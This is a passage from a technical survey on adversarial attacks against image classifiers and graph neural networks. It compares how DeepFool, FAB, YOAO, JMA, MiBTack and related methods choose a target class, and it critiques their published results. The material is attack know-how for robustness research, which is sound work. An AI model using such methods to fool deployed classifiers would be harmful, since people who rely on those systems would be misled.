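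Logits have a further advantage. Multiplying all of them by 10 changes no prediction and moves no boundary. The gap and its gradient both grow tenfold, so the linearised distance stays the same. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, prove that FAB, which chooses its class by this ratio at every step, returns the same altered image after any such rescaling, and also after adding a constant to all the logits. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee. Its gradient shrinks towards zero on correctly classified images as the logits grow, so a model can look robust to an attack on the loss merely because its logits are large. (Logarithms of the probabilities are harmless here, because they give the same gaps.)

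### Limits on pixel values

The formula allows pixels to take any value, but pixels in a real image must stay between 0 and 1. If the formula's change would push some pixels outside this range, the true minimum for the linearised problem is larger than $\tilde d_k$ or does not exist.

Suppose the two pixels in the example with classes A and B have the values 0.1 and 0.9. Class A requires the first pixel to drop by 0.333, but it can drop by only 0.1, so A is out of reach under the linear approximation. For class B, the first pixel can drop by 0.1, which closes 0.2 of the gap, and the second pixel must drop by 0.4 to close the remaining 0.8. The ℓ∞ distance to B rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the ℓ2 distance rises from 0.354 to 0.412. The limits on pixel values therefore change the nearest class in ℓ2 from A to B.

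For ℓ∞, the corrected distance is the smallest $s$ for which

$$\sum_i |v_i|\,\min(s,\, r_i) = g_k(x),$$

where $r_i$ is the room that pixel $i$ has in the helpful direction: $x_i$ if its gradient is positive and $1-x_i$ if it is negative. Sorting the pixels by $r_i$ makes $s$ easy to find. Croce and Hein credit earlier work by Hein and Andriushchenko with proving that the exact solution for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ pixels, about as long as sorting them. Except on very shallow networks, this costs far less than running the model. If no permitted image reaches the linearised boundary, FAB moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to its limit in the helpful direction, which is as close as the image can get.

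DeepFool handles the limits more crudely. It computes the step without them, then clips any pixel that has left the range. In the example with class B, clipping turns the ℓ∞ change of 0.25 per pixel into drops of 0.1 and 0.25. These drops close only 0.7 of the gap, so the step does not reach the boundary.

The effect of the pixel-value limits depends on the images and the distance measure. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the limits affect only pixels within about 0.03 of black or white. A typical photograph may have few of these, but most of a handwritten digit is pure black background. Background pixels that would need to get darker can't contribute because they are already black, but the plain formula still includes them in full.

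The plain ℓ1 formula is the least realistic, because it puts the whole change on one pixel. Scionis and colleagues use 12 as one of their standard ℓ1 budgets for CIFAR-10. No single value can move by more than 1, so a change of that size has to involve at least 12 values. The corrected ℓ1 change moves the pixel with the largest gradient as far as it will go, then does the same with the next largest, until the gap closes. A similar procedure works for ℓ0, which has no dual norm. It sorts the pixels by $|v_i|\,r_i$, the most that each can contribute, and counts how many it takes to close the gap.

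### The cost of one backward pass per class

A single forward pass gives all the logits and therefore all the gaps. The gradients take more computation because ordinary backpropagation returns the gradient of one number at a time. Ranking all the classes takes one forward pass and $K-1$ backward passes, or 10 passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Ranking the ImageNet classes therefore takes as much computation as five targeted attacks of a hundred steps each.

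The ranking uses only the norm of each gap's gradient, so a program can save memory by keeping the norm and discarding the gradient before computing the next one. A full table of gradients for one ImageNet picture would hold about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

Computing gradients only for the classes with the highest logits saves passes but may leave out the nearest class. Elsayed and colleagues did this when they used the linearised distance to train networks with more distant boundaries. They included all nine wrong classes for digits and CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet, because adding more increased computation without improving the results. With only one class, already chosen by its logit, the linearised distance no longer ranks the classes. That may be good enough for training, where each image is used many times and the runner-up can change, but it is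 a poor basis for measuring the distance to the nearest boundary.

Each estimate also comes with a specific change to the image, and one more forward pass will show whether that change works. It helps to make the step slightly longer than the formula gives, because even on a flat boundary the exact step only ties the two classes' scores. If the model misclassifies the altered image, the size of the change is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary, as with any successful attack.

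### Single-step DeepFool

DeepFool moves at every step towards the class with the smallest linearised distance, so its first iteration alone is a one-step attack of this kind. In *You Only Attack Once*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed the choice of class to make a single iteration succeed more often. Their method, YOAO, picks the class whose gradient differs most from that of the predicted class, that is, the one with the highest closing rate. It then computes the step length with DeepFool's formula.

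This choice ignores the gap, just as ranking by confidence ignores the closing rate. In the earlier cat picture, fox was 0.5 away, with a gap of 2.5 and a closing rate of 5. If truck's gap of 6.0 closed at a rate of 6, truck would be 1.0 away, but YOAO would still choose it over fox because its closing rate is higher. Leaving out the gap also doesn't save any computation, since the method still needs a gradient for every class to find the largest difference, and the forward pass already provides the gaps. Li and colleagues note that the attack becomes slow when there are many classes.

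Their success rates look impressive at first. On CIFAR-10, with a deliberately undertrained network that was right on 60% of images, one iteration of YOAO succeeded 94.0% of the time, against 24.93% for one iteration of DeepFool. On a network with 95.45% accuracy, the rates were 38.61% and 16.81%. (The comparison used 500 images, of which 24.93% is not a whole number, so something about the sample or the averaging is unclear.)

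These figures are weak evidence that YOAO chooses better targets. DeepFool picks the class with the shortest estimated step, so a first step towards any other class must be at least as long. A longer step is more likely to cross some boundary, including one that a shorter step towards a different class would have reached. Li and colleagues do report slightly larger changes for YOAO. They did not run a fair test of the targeting rule, which would give both methods steps of the same size.

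The pseudocode places the move inside a loop over the wrong classes, so a literal implementation would move a CIFAR-10 image nine times and add up the changes. That would no longer be a one-step attack, and it might explain some of the difference in success rates. DeepFool's original rule is better for finding the nearest boundary, even with a single step.

### JMA and the harder problem of a demanded class

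Forcing a model to predict a particular class is harder than causing just any error, because a third class may score higher than both the target class and the originally predicted class at the point where those two tie.

Suppose the logits are linear in two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, with cat at a constant 2, dog at $x_1$ and fox at $1 + x_1 + x_2$. The image is at the origin, where the model predicts cat. The linearised ℓ2 distance to dog is 2, at the point (2, 0), but fox has a logit of 3 there, so the model predicts fox. For the dog logit to be at least as high as the other two, $x_2$ must also fall by at least 1. The smallest such change is to (2, −1) and has size 2.24.

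Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, solve this problem for any number of classes. Applied to the logits of an ordinary classifier, their method looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that puts the demanded class $t$ level with or above every other class in the linear approximation:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad z_t(x) + \nabla z_t(x)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; z_i(x) + \nabla z_i(x)\cdot\delta \quad\text{for all } i \neq t.$$

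JMA stands for Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of all the logits' gradients. The smallest input change that moves the logits by a given amount $u$ has squared size $u^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} u$. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, a measure of length that weights some directions more than others. Here, a movement of the logits is short if a small change to the image can produce it. JMA searches for the shortest movement that gives class $t$ the largest logit.

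The best change turns out to be a weighted sum of pushes away from the rival classes:

$$\delta = \sum_{i \neq t} \lambda_i\,\big(\nabla z_t(x) - \nabla z_i(x)\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Non-negative least squares, a standard numerical method, finds the weights $\lambda_i$. A rival gets a weight of zero if class $t$ would outscore it anyway. In the example, the weights are 2 for cat and 1 for fox. If only the predicted class has a positive weight, the formula reduces to the ordinary linearised step. This happens at the nearest boundary, where no third class outscores the two that meet there, so JMA cannot improve that estimate. It is useful for estimating how large a perturbation is needed to make the model classify a picture of a cat as "dog" specifically.

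JMA must compute a gradient for every logit and solve the least-squares problem. The derivation leaves out the pixel limits, on the assumption that small changes will rarely violate them, and the algorithm clips the result afterwards. If the altered image does not yet belong to the target class, JMA takes only a small step in the calculated direction and starts again from there.

Tondi and colleagues tested this repeated version on 200 images per task, each with a randomly chosen target. On a traffic-sign classifier, JMA succeeded on 81% of images at one setting, in about 7 seconds per image. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack succeeded on 82% but took about 1,885 seconds. JMA's reported error was twice as high. Tondi and colleagues call this measure a mean squared error but give the formula for its square root, so JMA's changes to the images were either 1.4 or 2 times as large. They attribute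 the excess to JMA altering all the scores, while the slower attack concentrates on the target's. That cannot be the whole explanation, because JMA's answer would be the smallest possible for a truly linear model. The excess must come from the curvature of the network, the clipping or the repeated steps.

JMA had a clearer advantage on networks that represent each class by a pattern across several outputs, where raising a single score is not enough. At one setting on such a network, trained on CIFAR-10, a single linearised step must have reached the demanded class for at least 90% of the images, because every attack ends with six rounds of binary search to shorten the change and the average total was 6.10 rounds, with a success rate of 100%. On ordinary classifiers, one step was less often enough. Even at the settings with the fewest rounds, JMA needed an average of 6 further updates on a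 2,000-class version of ImageNet and 10 on the traffic signs.

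## Graphs: testing one edge change for each class

Unlike a pixel, which can change by any amount, an edge in a graph is either present or absent. The smallest change an attacker can make is therefore to add or delete one edge, which is too large a change for a gradient to estimate its effect accurately. But a single edge change is simple enough to test directly. For each wrong class, an attack can make the best single change towards that class and measure how much it narrows the gap between the scores of that class and the correct one.

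### Graph neural networks and edge flips

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs. In Cora, a standard benchmark dataset, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 features and belongs to one of seven classes.

A graph neural network classifies a node from its own features and those of the nodes around it. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used type, each layer takes a weighted sum over a node and its neighbours and then applies learned weights. After two layers, a node's scores depend on everything up to two edges away. This helps because neighbours often belong to the same class, but it also lets an attacker change a node's prediction by giving it different neighbours, without altering its own features.

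*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, the first attack of this kind. The attacker can make a limited number of changes, called the budget. An edge flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. An evasion attack flips edges after the network is trained, while a poisoning attack flips them before. Evasion attacks are more like the attacks on images.

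Counting flips is like the ℓ0 measure for images. In the version of Cora with 2,485 nodes, an attacker who changes only the edges of one target node has 2,484 possible single flips, about 3.1 million pairs and 2.6 billion triples. The attacker can easily try all the single flips but not all the triples.

Zügner and colleagues argue that gradients are poorly suited to such discrete choices. A simplified network that only averages illustrates the problem. Suppose a node and its two neighbours each contribute a gap of 2 in favour of the predicted class, so the average is 2. Adding a neighbour that contributes −3 lowers the average to (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75. Taking a gradient requires treating the new edge as if it could have any strength $a$ between 0 and 1, which makes the gap $(6-3a)/(3+a)$. The slope at $a=0$ is −5/3, so the gradient estimate of the gap after adding the edge is 2 − 5/3 ≈ 0.33.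 Running the network once with the edge in place gives the correct 0.75.

Gradients still help many attacks sort through thousands of candidates. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) applies projected gradient descent to edges. Later attacks do this by letting each flip take a fractional value during the search. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) tries to distort the network's confidence without changing the labels, so it uses a gradient to predict whether a single flip will change a node's label. This prediction also makes the runner-up assumption. It compares only the two most probable classes, so it would miss a flip that lifts a third class above both.

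### How MiBTack adjusts its edge budget

MiBTack, short for minimum-budget topology attack, looks for the fewest edge flips that make a network misclassify a given node. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* because earlier attacks fixed the budget in advance. Such an attack fails if the budget is too small, and if the budget is too large, it flips more edges than necessary and is a poor measure of the node's robustness.

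The attack has full access to the network and changes only the target node's own edges. Write $a$ for the node's list of edges, with 1 for each node it is joined to and 0 for each other node, and $\delta$ for the list of flips. The altered list is

$$a' = a + (1-2a)\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so that a flip adds 1 to a missing edge and subtracts 1 from an existing one. The loss is the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, measured in probabilities.

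During the search, the entries of $\delta$ can be fractions. With the published settings, the procedure is roughly this:

```
budget = 1
delta  = best single flip towards the most promising class

repeat:
    move delta one gradient step, so as to lower the loss
    keep only the largest entries of delta, as many as the budget allows
    turn every entry that is left into a full flip; run the network
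    if the node is misclassified:
        save these flips if they are the fewest so far
        budget = the smaller of (budget - 1) and (0.9 * budget)
    otherwise:
        budget = the larger of (budget + 1) and (1.1 * budget)
```

To keep only the largest entries, MiBTack subtracts the largest entry that doesn't fit in the budget from every entry and sets any negative results to zero. With a budget of 2 and entries of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it subtracts 0.3 from each, leaving 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. It then tests the network with the two remaining edges fully flipped, because testing on fractional edges would not show whether a real graph fools the network.

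The budget changes by one edge at a time up to ten edges, and by a tenth above that. It therefore hovers around the number of flips at which the attack starts to succeed, and the search keeps the smallest set of flips that worked. After its first success, the attack runs for up to 800 more rounds, with steps that shrink towards the end. Zhang and colleagues report that it usually settles within 200 rounds.

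The attack made a GCN misclassify all 250 randomly chosen nodes in each of four graphs, using 330 edge flips in total on Cora. Two fixed-budget attacks that allowed each node as many flips as it had neighbours used more than twice as many flips on the same nodes and still left 2% to 3% of them correctly classified.

### Choosing a class before the search starts

Without the special start, the search would begin from the unmodified graph, where the loss contains only the correct class and the runner-up. The first gradient step would therefore move toward the runner-up. That step usually raises the runner-up's probability, so the next step tends to move toward it too. The first step can thus determine which boundary the search reaches, even if another is nearer.

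To prevent this, MiBTack finds, for each wrong class, the single edge flip that most reduces the gap between that class and the correct one. It compares the results to pick a class, then starts the search with that class's flip already made. Running the full search towards every class would be more reliable, but Zhang and colleagues rule it out as too slow.

They do not describe how they find the best flip. One way is to run a forward pass for each of the 2,484 candidates in Cora. Every pass returns the scores of all the classes, so seven classes need no more passes than two. The other way is, for each wrong class, to compute one gradient, take the flip with the largest predicted effect and check it with a forward pass. That takes about a dozen passes for Cora's six wrong classes, but it can miss the best flip for the reason the averaging example showed.

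The chosen class determines only where the search starts. The loss does not include that class specifically, and the search follows whichever wrong class has the highest probability. The choice therefore redirects the search only if the first flip makes the chosen class more probable than every other wrong class. Otherwise, the gradient goes back to favoring the runner-up.

### Cora node 352

To show that the runner-up is a poor guide, Zhang and colleagues give the probabilities for one node of Cora, number 352. The GCN gives the correct class 0.8571. The six wrong classes, sorted by probability, compare as follows:

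| Probability of the wrong class | Gap in probability | Gap in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0550 | 0.8021 | 2.75 |
| 0.0361 | 0.8210 | 3.17 |
| 0.0215 | 0.8356 | 3.69 |
| 0.0133 | 0.8438 | 4.17 |
| 0.0130 | 0.8441 | 4.19 |
| 0.0039 | 0.8532 | 5.39 |

They argue that the runner-up, at 0.0550, is only slightly more probable than the other wrong classes and so probably does not mark the nearest boundary. This looks right on the scale of probabilities, where the largest gap exceeds the smallest by only 6.4%.

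But probability gaps always look similar when a model is confident. The wrong classes have a total probability of 0.143, so their gaps can't differ by more than that. The gap in log-probability, which equals the gap in logits, is a better scale for judging distance because softmax distorts probability gaps. On that scale, the last class's gap is almost twice the runner-up's.

The example therefore supports only the weaker claim that the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest. The logit gap for the class at 0.0361 is 15% larger than the runner-up's, so its boundary is nearer if the gap closes more than 1.15 times as fast, which would not be surprising. The last class's gap would have to close more than 1.96 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues do not report which boundary was nearest for this node.

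By the same figures, the class at 0.0361 overtakes the runner-up only if one flip raises its logit by 0.42 relative to the runner-up's. The last class needs a relative rise of 2.65.

MiBTack measures the effect of each flip in probabilities too, which biases the choice of class towards the runner-up, even though the test is meant to check whether another class is nearer. Suppose the best flip towards the runner-up raises its logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability gap to the runner-up then falls by 0.156. An equally strong flip towards the class with probability 0.0361 lowers that class's gap by 0.106, and one towards the last class lowers its gap by only 0.012. If the attack starts with the class whose gap falls most, it chooses the class with probability 0.0361 only if that class's logit rises by at least 1.28, although a rise of 1.15 would already make it nearer than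 the runner-up if further flips had the same effect. Using logits would remove this bias without extra computation.

More robust nodes do tend to have higher confidence. When Zhang and colleagues sorted nodes into ten groups by the number of flips they needed, the groups that needed more flips had higher average confidence. As with images, this does not show which class is nearest for any one node.

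### Three rules for picking the class

Once an attack knows the gap to each class and how far the best single flip lowers it, it can pick the class with the largest drop, the class with the smallest remaining gap, or the class with the smallest ratio of gap to drop. Two made-up nodes, each with two wrong classes, are enough to make the rules disagree:

| Node | Class | Gap | Drop from the best flip | Remaining gap | Gap divided by drop |
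|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 2 | C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 8 |
| 2 | D | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 7 |

If every further flip worked as well as the first, the ratio in the last column would be the number of flips needed. The class with the smallest ratio is the right choice on both nodes. On node 1, A takes four flips, while B, which has the largest drop, takes six. On node 2, D takes seven flips, while C, which has the smallest remaining gap, takes eight. The ratio is again the linearised distance, with the measured effect of a real flip as the closing rate.

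The smallest remaining gap is the right criterion when no more flips will follow. Nettack's stated goal is of this type: among all graphs within the budget, find the one where some wrong class leads the original class by the most in log-probability. An attack that has just made the first of several flips is in a different position. (All this matters only if one flip is not enough. If a flip brings any gap below zero, the search is over, and both the ratio and the remaining gap will find such a class. The largest drop can miss it.)

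Flips rarely keep their full effect, and the averaging network shows what this does to the three rules. Suppose the node and its neighbours, $n$ nodes in all, each contribute a gap of $g$ to some class, and the attacker can add as many neighbours as needed that contribute $-h$. After $m$ additions the gap is

$$\frac{ng - mh}{n+m},$$

which reaches zero at $m = ng/h$. The first addition lowers the gap by $(g+h)/(n+1)$. The largest drop therefore goes to the class with the largest $g+h$, which rewards a class for being far behind. The remaining gap is $(ng-h)/(n+1)$. When the node has many neighbours, $g$ dominates this expression, so the rule mostly picks the runner-up.

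The ratio is $(n+1)\,g/(g+h)$. This underestimates the true number, sometimes by a lot. With $n=30$, $g=2$ and $h=3$, it gives 12.4 instead of 20. But the ratio grows whenever $g/h$ grows, so it puts the classes in the correct order. This order may be wrong for real networks, which weight edges by the number of neighbours at each end and have more than one layer.

*Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) used the ratio on graphs several years before MiBTack. Its attack, GUA, looks for a few "anchor" nodes such that flipping the edges between them and almost any target node makes the network misclassify the target. GUA finds the anchors by going through the training nodes one at a time and running DeepFool, which uses this ratio to pick a class, while letting edges take fractional values. On Cora, an average of 7.9 anchors fooled the GCN on 84% of test nodes.

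GUA's ratio is not quite right for counting edges because it uses probabilities and takes the ℓ2 length of the gradient as its closing rate. The ℓ2 length assumes that the attacker can change thousands of edges slightly. For whole flips, the largest single entry of the gradient would be a better match. The error does little harm in GUA, where a workable direction matters more than an exact count.

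The results also suggest that averaging is a reasonable first approximation of how these attacks work. The anchors nearly always belonged to a single class, and 99.9% of the successfully attacked nodes were classified into it. Nodes with few neighbours were easier to attack. On Cora, successful targets had 4.29 neighbours on average, while unsuccessful ones had 7.08. This is consistent with the formula $m = ng/h$, in which $m$ grows with the size of the neighbourhood.

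Which rule MiBTack itself uses is unclear. The main text of the paper has it choose the class with the "largest descent" of the loss, which is the largest drop. Equation 13 in its appendix reads

$$c^\star = \arg\max_c\, \mathcal{L}_{CW}(a_v + \delta_v^c,\, c),$$

and defines $\mathcal{L}_{CW}$ as the gap left after the flip. Taken literally, this selects the class with the largest remaining gap, the least promising of all. It makes sense as the smallest remaining gap if "max" should be "min", or as the largest drop if the formula should contain the change in the loss. Signs elsewhere in the paper are no help, since the printed gradient step also adds the gradient of a loss that the attack is trying to lower. Zhang and colleagues link to code for the networks they attacked but not for MiBTack, and no public version of it seems to exist.

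The two sensible readings seldom disagree when the prediction is confident. At node 352 the starting gaps differ by at most 0.051, so both readings pick the same class whenever that class's drop exceeds every other class's by more than 0.051. The choice matters more for nodes where the wrong classes have very different probabilities. The ratio, computed in logits, is the better choice for reimplementing the attack.

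### How many edges the start saved

Zhang and colleagues ran MiBTack against a GCN with and without the start, on the same four graphs. Polblogs is a network of political blogs, and CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks like Cora. The attack fooled the GCN on all 250 nodes either way, so the total number of flips is a fair comparison:

| Graph | Classes | Flips without the start | Flips with the start | Saving |
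|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 364 | 330 | 34 (9.3%) |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 459 | 444 | 15 (3.3%) |
| PubMed | 3 | 353 | 348 | 5 (1.4%) |
| Polblogs | 2 | 1,967 | 1,961 | 6 (0.3%) |

The saving is smaller when there are fewer classes, as one would expect if the start works by finding a nearer boundary. But Polblogs has two classes, so there is only one wrong class and no choice of boundary. The six flips saved there must come from beginning with a good flip already in place, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the table gives one total per setting and no spread over repeated runs.

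The head start presumably helps on the other graphs as well, so the 34 flips on Cora are not all due to a better choice of class. Subtracting the six flips on Polblogs would not isolate the effect of that choice, because nodes in Polblogs need about eight flips each and nodes in Cora need fewer than one and a half. A clean test would compare starting from the best flip towards the runner-up with starting from the best flip towards the chosen class, but the ablation does not include one. It does include a version that replaces the gradient search with a greedy search, but the totals are almost identical to those of FGA, an older greedy attack, so the effect of the start cannot be measured separately from them.

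On Cora, the start still made a practical difference. The best older attack needed 357 flips, while MiBTack needed 364 without the start and 330 with it. The 9% saving also understates the effect. If every node needed at least one flip, 250 of the 364 were unavoidable, and the start removed 34 of the remaining 114, or 30%. By the same calculation, it removed 7% of the remaining flips on CiteSeer and 5% on PubMed.

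With 330 flips over 250 nodes and at least one each, at least 170 nodes took exactly one. For these nodes, testing each possible flip on its own would find the true minimum rather than an estimate, whichever class it led to. The choice of class can therefore matter only for the other nodes, at most a third of the total.

Other experiments suggest that one flip is often not enough. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks under common rules. With one flip per node, the six established attacks made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the target nodes on Cora. The attacker's knowledge explains part of the difference. In the benchmark, the attacker computed the flips on a substitute network it had trained. An attack can lose much of its strength when it is transferred to another network. When Zhang and colleagues reused flips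 found on a GCN against a defended network, the defended network's accuracy on the target nodes recovered from zero to about 70%.

The average number of flips also depends on which nodes are attacked, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers picked them. Ngo and colleagues used 50 correctly classified nodes per run, including the ten with the most neighbours and the ten with the largest margins, which are hard to fool. MiBTack used a random sample of 250 test nodes, and the paper does not mention excluding those the GCN already misclassified.

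MiBTack's totals, like any attack's, are also upper bounds. On PubMed, Nettack needed fewer flips than MiBTack against two of the three types of network (359 versus 364, and 514 versus 527), so some of the budgets that MiBTack returned there cannot have been minimal.

### Minimum-edit searches since MiBTack

No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to build directly on MiBTack's way of picking a class. The closest work comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which looks for the smallest change to a graph that would have led to a different prediction. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines edge deletions, which such explanations traditionally use, with edge additions, which attacks mostly use. In its example, a model rejects a loan because the applicant has three connections and needs more than three, so adding one edge can reverse the decision but deleting edges cannot.

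*ATEX-CF* minimises a weighted sum of three terms: one for changing the prediction, one for the number of flips and one for how implausible the new graph looks. The first term only pushes the node away from its original class. The method never estimates which other class is nearest, so the search follows whatever direction the gradient takes at the start, which MiBTack's start was meant to prevent. The plausibility term suits an explanation but not a measurement of robustness, because the result need not be the smallest change. For example, an applicant could get the loan by connecting to a billionaire, but the term steers the search towards an ordinary peer.

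*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, 2026) compares six methods that both add and delete edges and calls the problem "far from solved". The methods often trade off the size of the change against the number of inputs they can handle and the quality of the explanations.

Fixed-budget attacks have kept improving too. *EvA* (2025) evolves sets of flips by trial and selection instead of using gradients, and it lowers accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. Gradient searches were evidently missing many successful sets of flips, and a search like MiBTack's may well miss some too.

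Exact verifiers could find the true minimum number of edge flips needed to change a node's prediction. A verifier either proves that no set of flips within a budget changes the prediction or produces one that does, so it can be run with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds such a set. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) built a verifier that handles Cora and CiteSeer in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*. They report that *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) describes a faster one. The main obstacle is added edges, because there are many more possible additions than deletions and the work grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may change. Liu and colleagues therefore allow additions only from a small sample for each node, whereas MiBTack can add an edge to any node in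 the graph.

Verifiers must also decide which wrong classes to check. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) computes the worst-case gap to each wrong class separately and counts a node as robust only if every gap stays positive. Liu and colleagues instead use a single condition on the highest-scoring wrong class, which covers every wrong class. An earlier exact verifier, SCIP-MPNN, saves time by checking only the class numbered immediately after the predicted one. On Cora, this leaves five of the six wrong classes unchecked, and which class it checks depends on an arbitrary numbering.

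## Estimating once or again at every step

An attack can rank the wrong classes once, on the unmodified input, and aim at the same class throughout, or it can rank them again after every step and change target when another class looks nearer. Ranking once takes less computation, but the attack cannot correct a bad initial estimate. Ranking again uses gradients from points closer to the boundary, where the linear approximation extends over a shorter distance, but any movement towards an abandoned class may remain in the final perturbation.

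### DeepFool

With only one wrong class, DeepFool is Newton's method. It replaces the gap with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where the approximation is zero, and repeats from there. With several wrong classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add a choice before each move. Starting from $x_0 = x$, the attack computes every gap and its gradient at the current point $x_i$ and picks the class $k_i$ with the smallest linearised distance from that point. It then takes the shortest step that would close the gap to $k_i$ if that gap were linear:

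$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g_{k_i}(x_i)}{\|\nabla g_{k_i}(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_{k_i}(x_i).$$

Here $c$ is still the class predicted on the original image. The loop stops as soon as the prediction changes from $c$ to any other class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2% so that the image ends up beyond the boundary.

The attack usually needed fewer than three steps. On a small network for handwritten digits, the change it made averaged 20% of the image's ℓ2 norm and took 0.11 seconds to compute. An older optimisation method's changes averaged 25% and took more than 4 seconds.

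They also warn that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest change. Each step is the shortest one from the current point, but robustness depends on the distance from the original image. Take an image with two inputs, both starting at zero, and two wrong classes with the gaps

$$g_A = 1 - 2x_1 + 2x_1^2, \qquad g_B = 1.2 - 2x_2.$$

The linearised distances at the start are 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B, so DeepFool moves to (0.5, 0). The gap to A is still 0.5 there, and its gradient has dropped to zero. This gap never falls below 0.5, so A has no boundary anywhere. DeepFool then switches to B and moves to (0.5, 0.6), where the model's prediction changes. An attack committed to A would have failed, but DeepFool succeeds because it ranks the classes again after the first step. The final perturbation still includes that wasted step, so its size is 0.78, while the nearest boundary point, (0, 0.6),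 is 0.6 away.

Ranking the classes again at each step also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. On GoogLeNet, which has 1,000 classes, three steps would take about 3,000 passes if each step ranked every class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 800 milliseconds per image, only ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method, which takes two passes. The version they timed therefore probably ranked only a few classes. In CleverHans, a library of attacks, users can set the number of classes, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

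That report also describes DeepFool as unusable for targeted attacks. This is true of the published algorithm, which always selects the class itself, but the step formula works equally well with a fixed class. Mickisch and colleagues mention a study that used a single such targeted step to estimate boundary distances on training images.

### FAB's pull back towards the original image

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) picks its class at every step by the same rule as DeepFool. Unlike DeepFool, Croce and Hein's attack keeps looking for smaller changes after it has found one that works.

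Once FAB has picked a class, it computes two points on that class's linearised boundary, both within the pixel limits. One is the point closest to the current image $x_i$, and the other is the point closest to the original image $x$. If the two images are $s_i$ and $s_0$ away from the linearised boundary, the next image is a blend of the two points,

$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,P(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_0},\ \alpha_{\max}\right),$$

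where $P$ stands for moving to the closest point on the linearised boundary. The cap $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.1 for digits and CIFAR-10, so the pull towards the original is gentle. It has to be, because the linear approximation comes from the current image and may be poor near the original. FAB also lengthens both moves slightly (by 5% on these datasets) to help it cross the boundary.

Whenever the new image fools the model, FAB saves it if it is the closest to the original so far, then moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. At the end, it uses three forward passes to search the line between the best image and the original for a closer crossing of the decision boundary.

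In the example with classes A and B, FAB's first step also goes to (0.5, 0), because the current and original images are still the same. Leaving out the 5% extension and counting a tie as a success, the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Final point | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on class A | (0.5, 0) | fails |
| DeepFool | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.78 |
| FAB, first success | (0.45, 0.6) | 0.75 |
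| FAB, ten rounds later | (0.06, 0.6) | 0.60 |

Each round of FAB after the first success removes about 18% of the remaining wasted step. A bad first choice of class therefore does much less harm in FAB than in DeepFool.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six models for digits and CIFAR-10, each at five ℓ2 budgets. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool left robust accuracy 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack. Restarts explain part of FAB's advantage, but on an adversarially trained digit model, FAB beat DeepFool even without them. On that model, removing the pull towards the original image weakened FAB with the same number of restarts.

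FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step. Croce and Hein count these gradients as one backward pass, because one pass could in principle return them all, and get a total of three passes per step. The FAB code in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, runs a separate backward pass for each class, for a total of 12 passes per step on CIFAR-10 and 1,002 on ImageNet.

For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein therefore offer a targeted version, which fixes the target class in advance and needs only one gradient per step. It targets the runner-up first, then the next most confident classes in further restarts. Any misclassification still counts as a success. When it targeted the nine most confident wrong classes, this version almost always gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Ordinary FAB was almost always better on digits.

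This result compares nine fixed targets with a single target that can change during the run. CIFAR-10 has only nine incorrect classes, so choosing nine targets by confidence excludes none of them. The result shows that trying many classes is valuable, but not that a single run does better with a fixed target than when it ranks the classes again at every step.

The Torchattacks version discards changes larger than a budget, 8/255 by default, and stops attacking an image once any target has succeeded within that budget. The distance it returns is for the first class that worked, which may not be the nearest. Running each target separately with a large budget and keeping the smallest change avoids both problems when measuring distances.

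### Margin loss

Margin loss is the cheapest way to let the target change. Carlini and Wagner made it popular, and it is simply the smallest gap with its sign reversed:

$$L(x) = \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x) - z_c(x) = -\min_{k \neq c} g_k(x).$$

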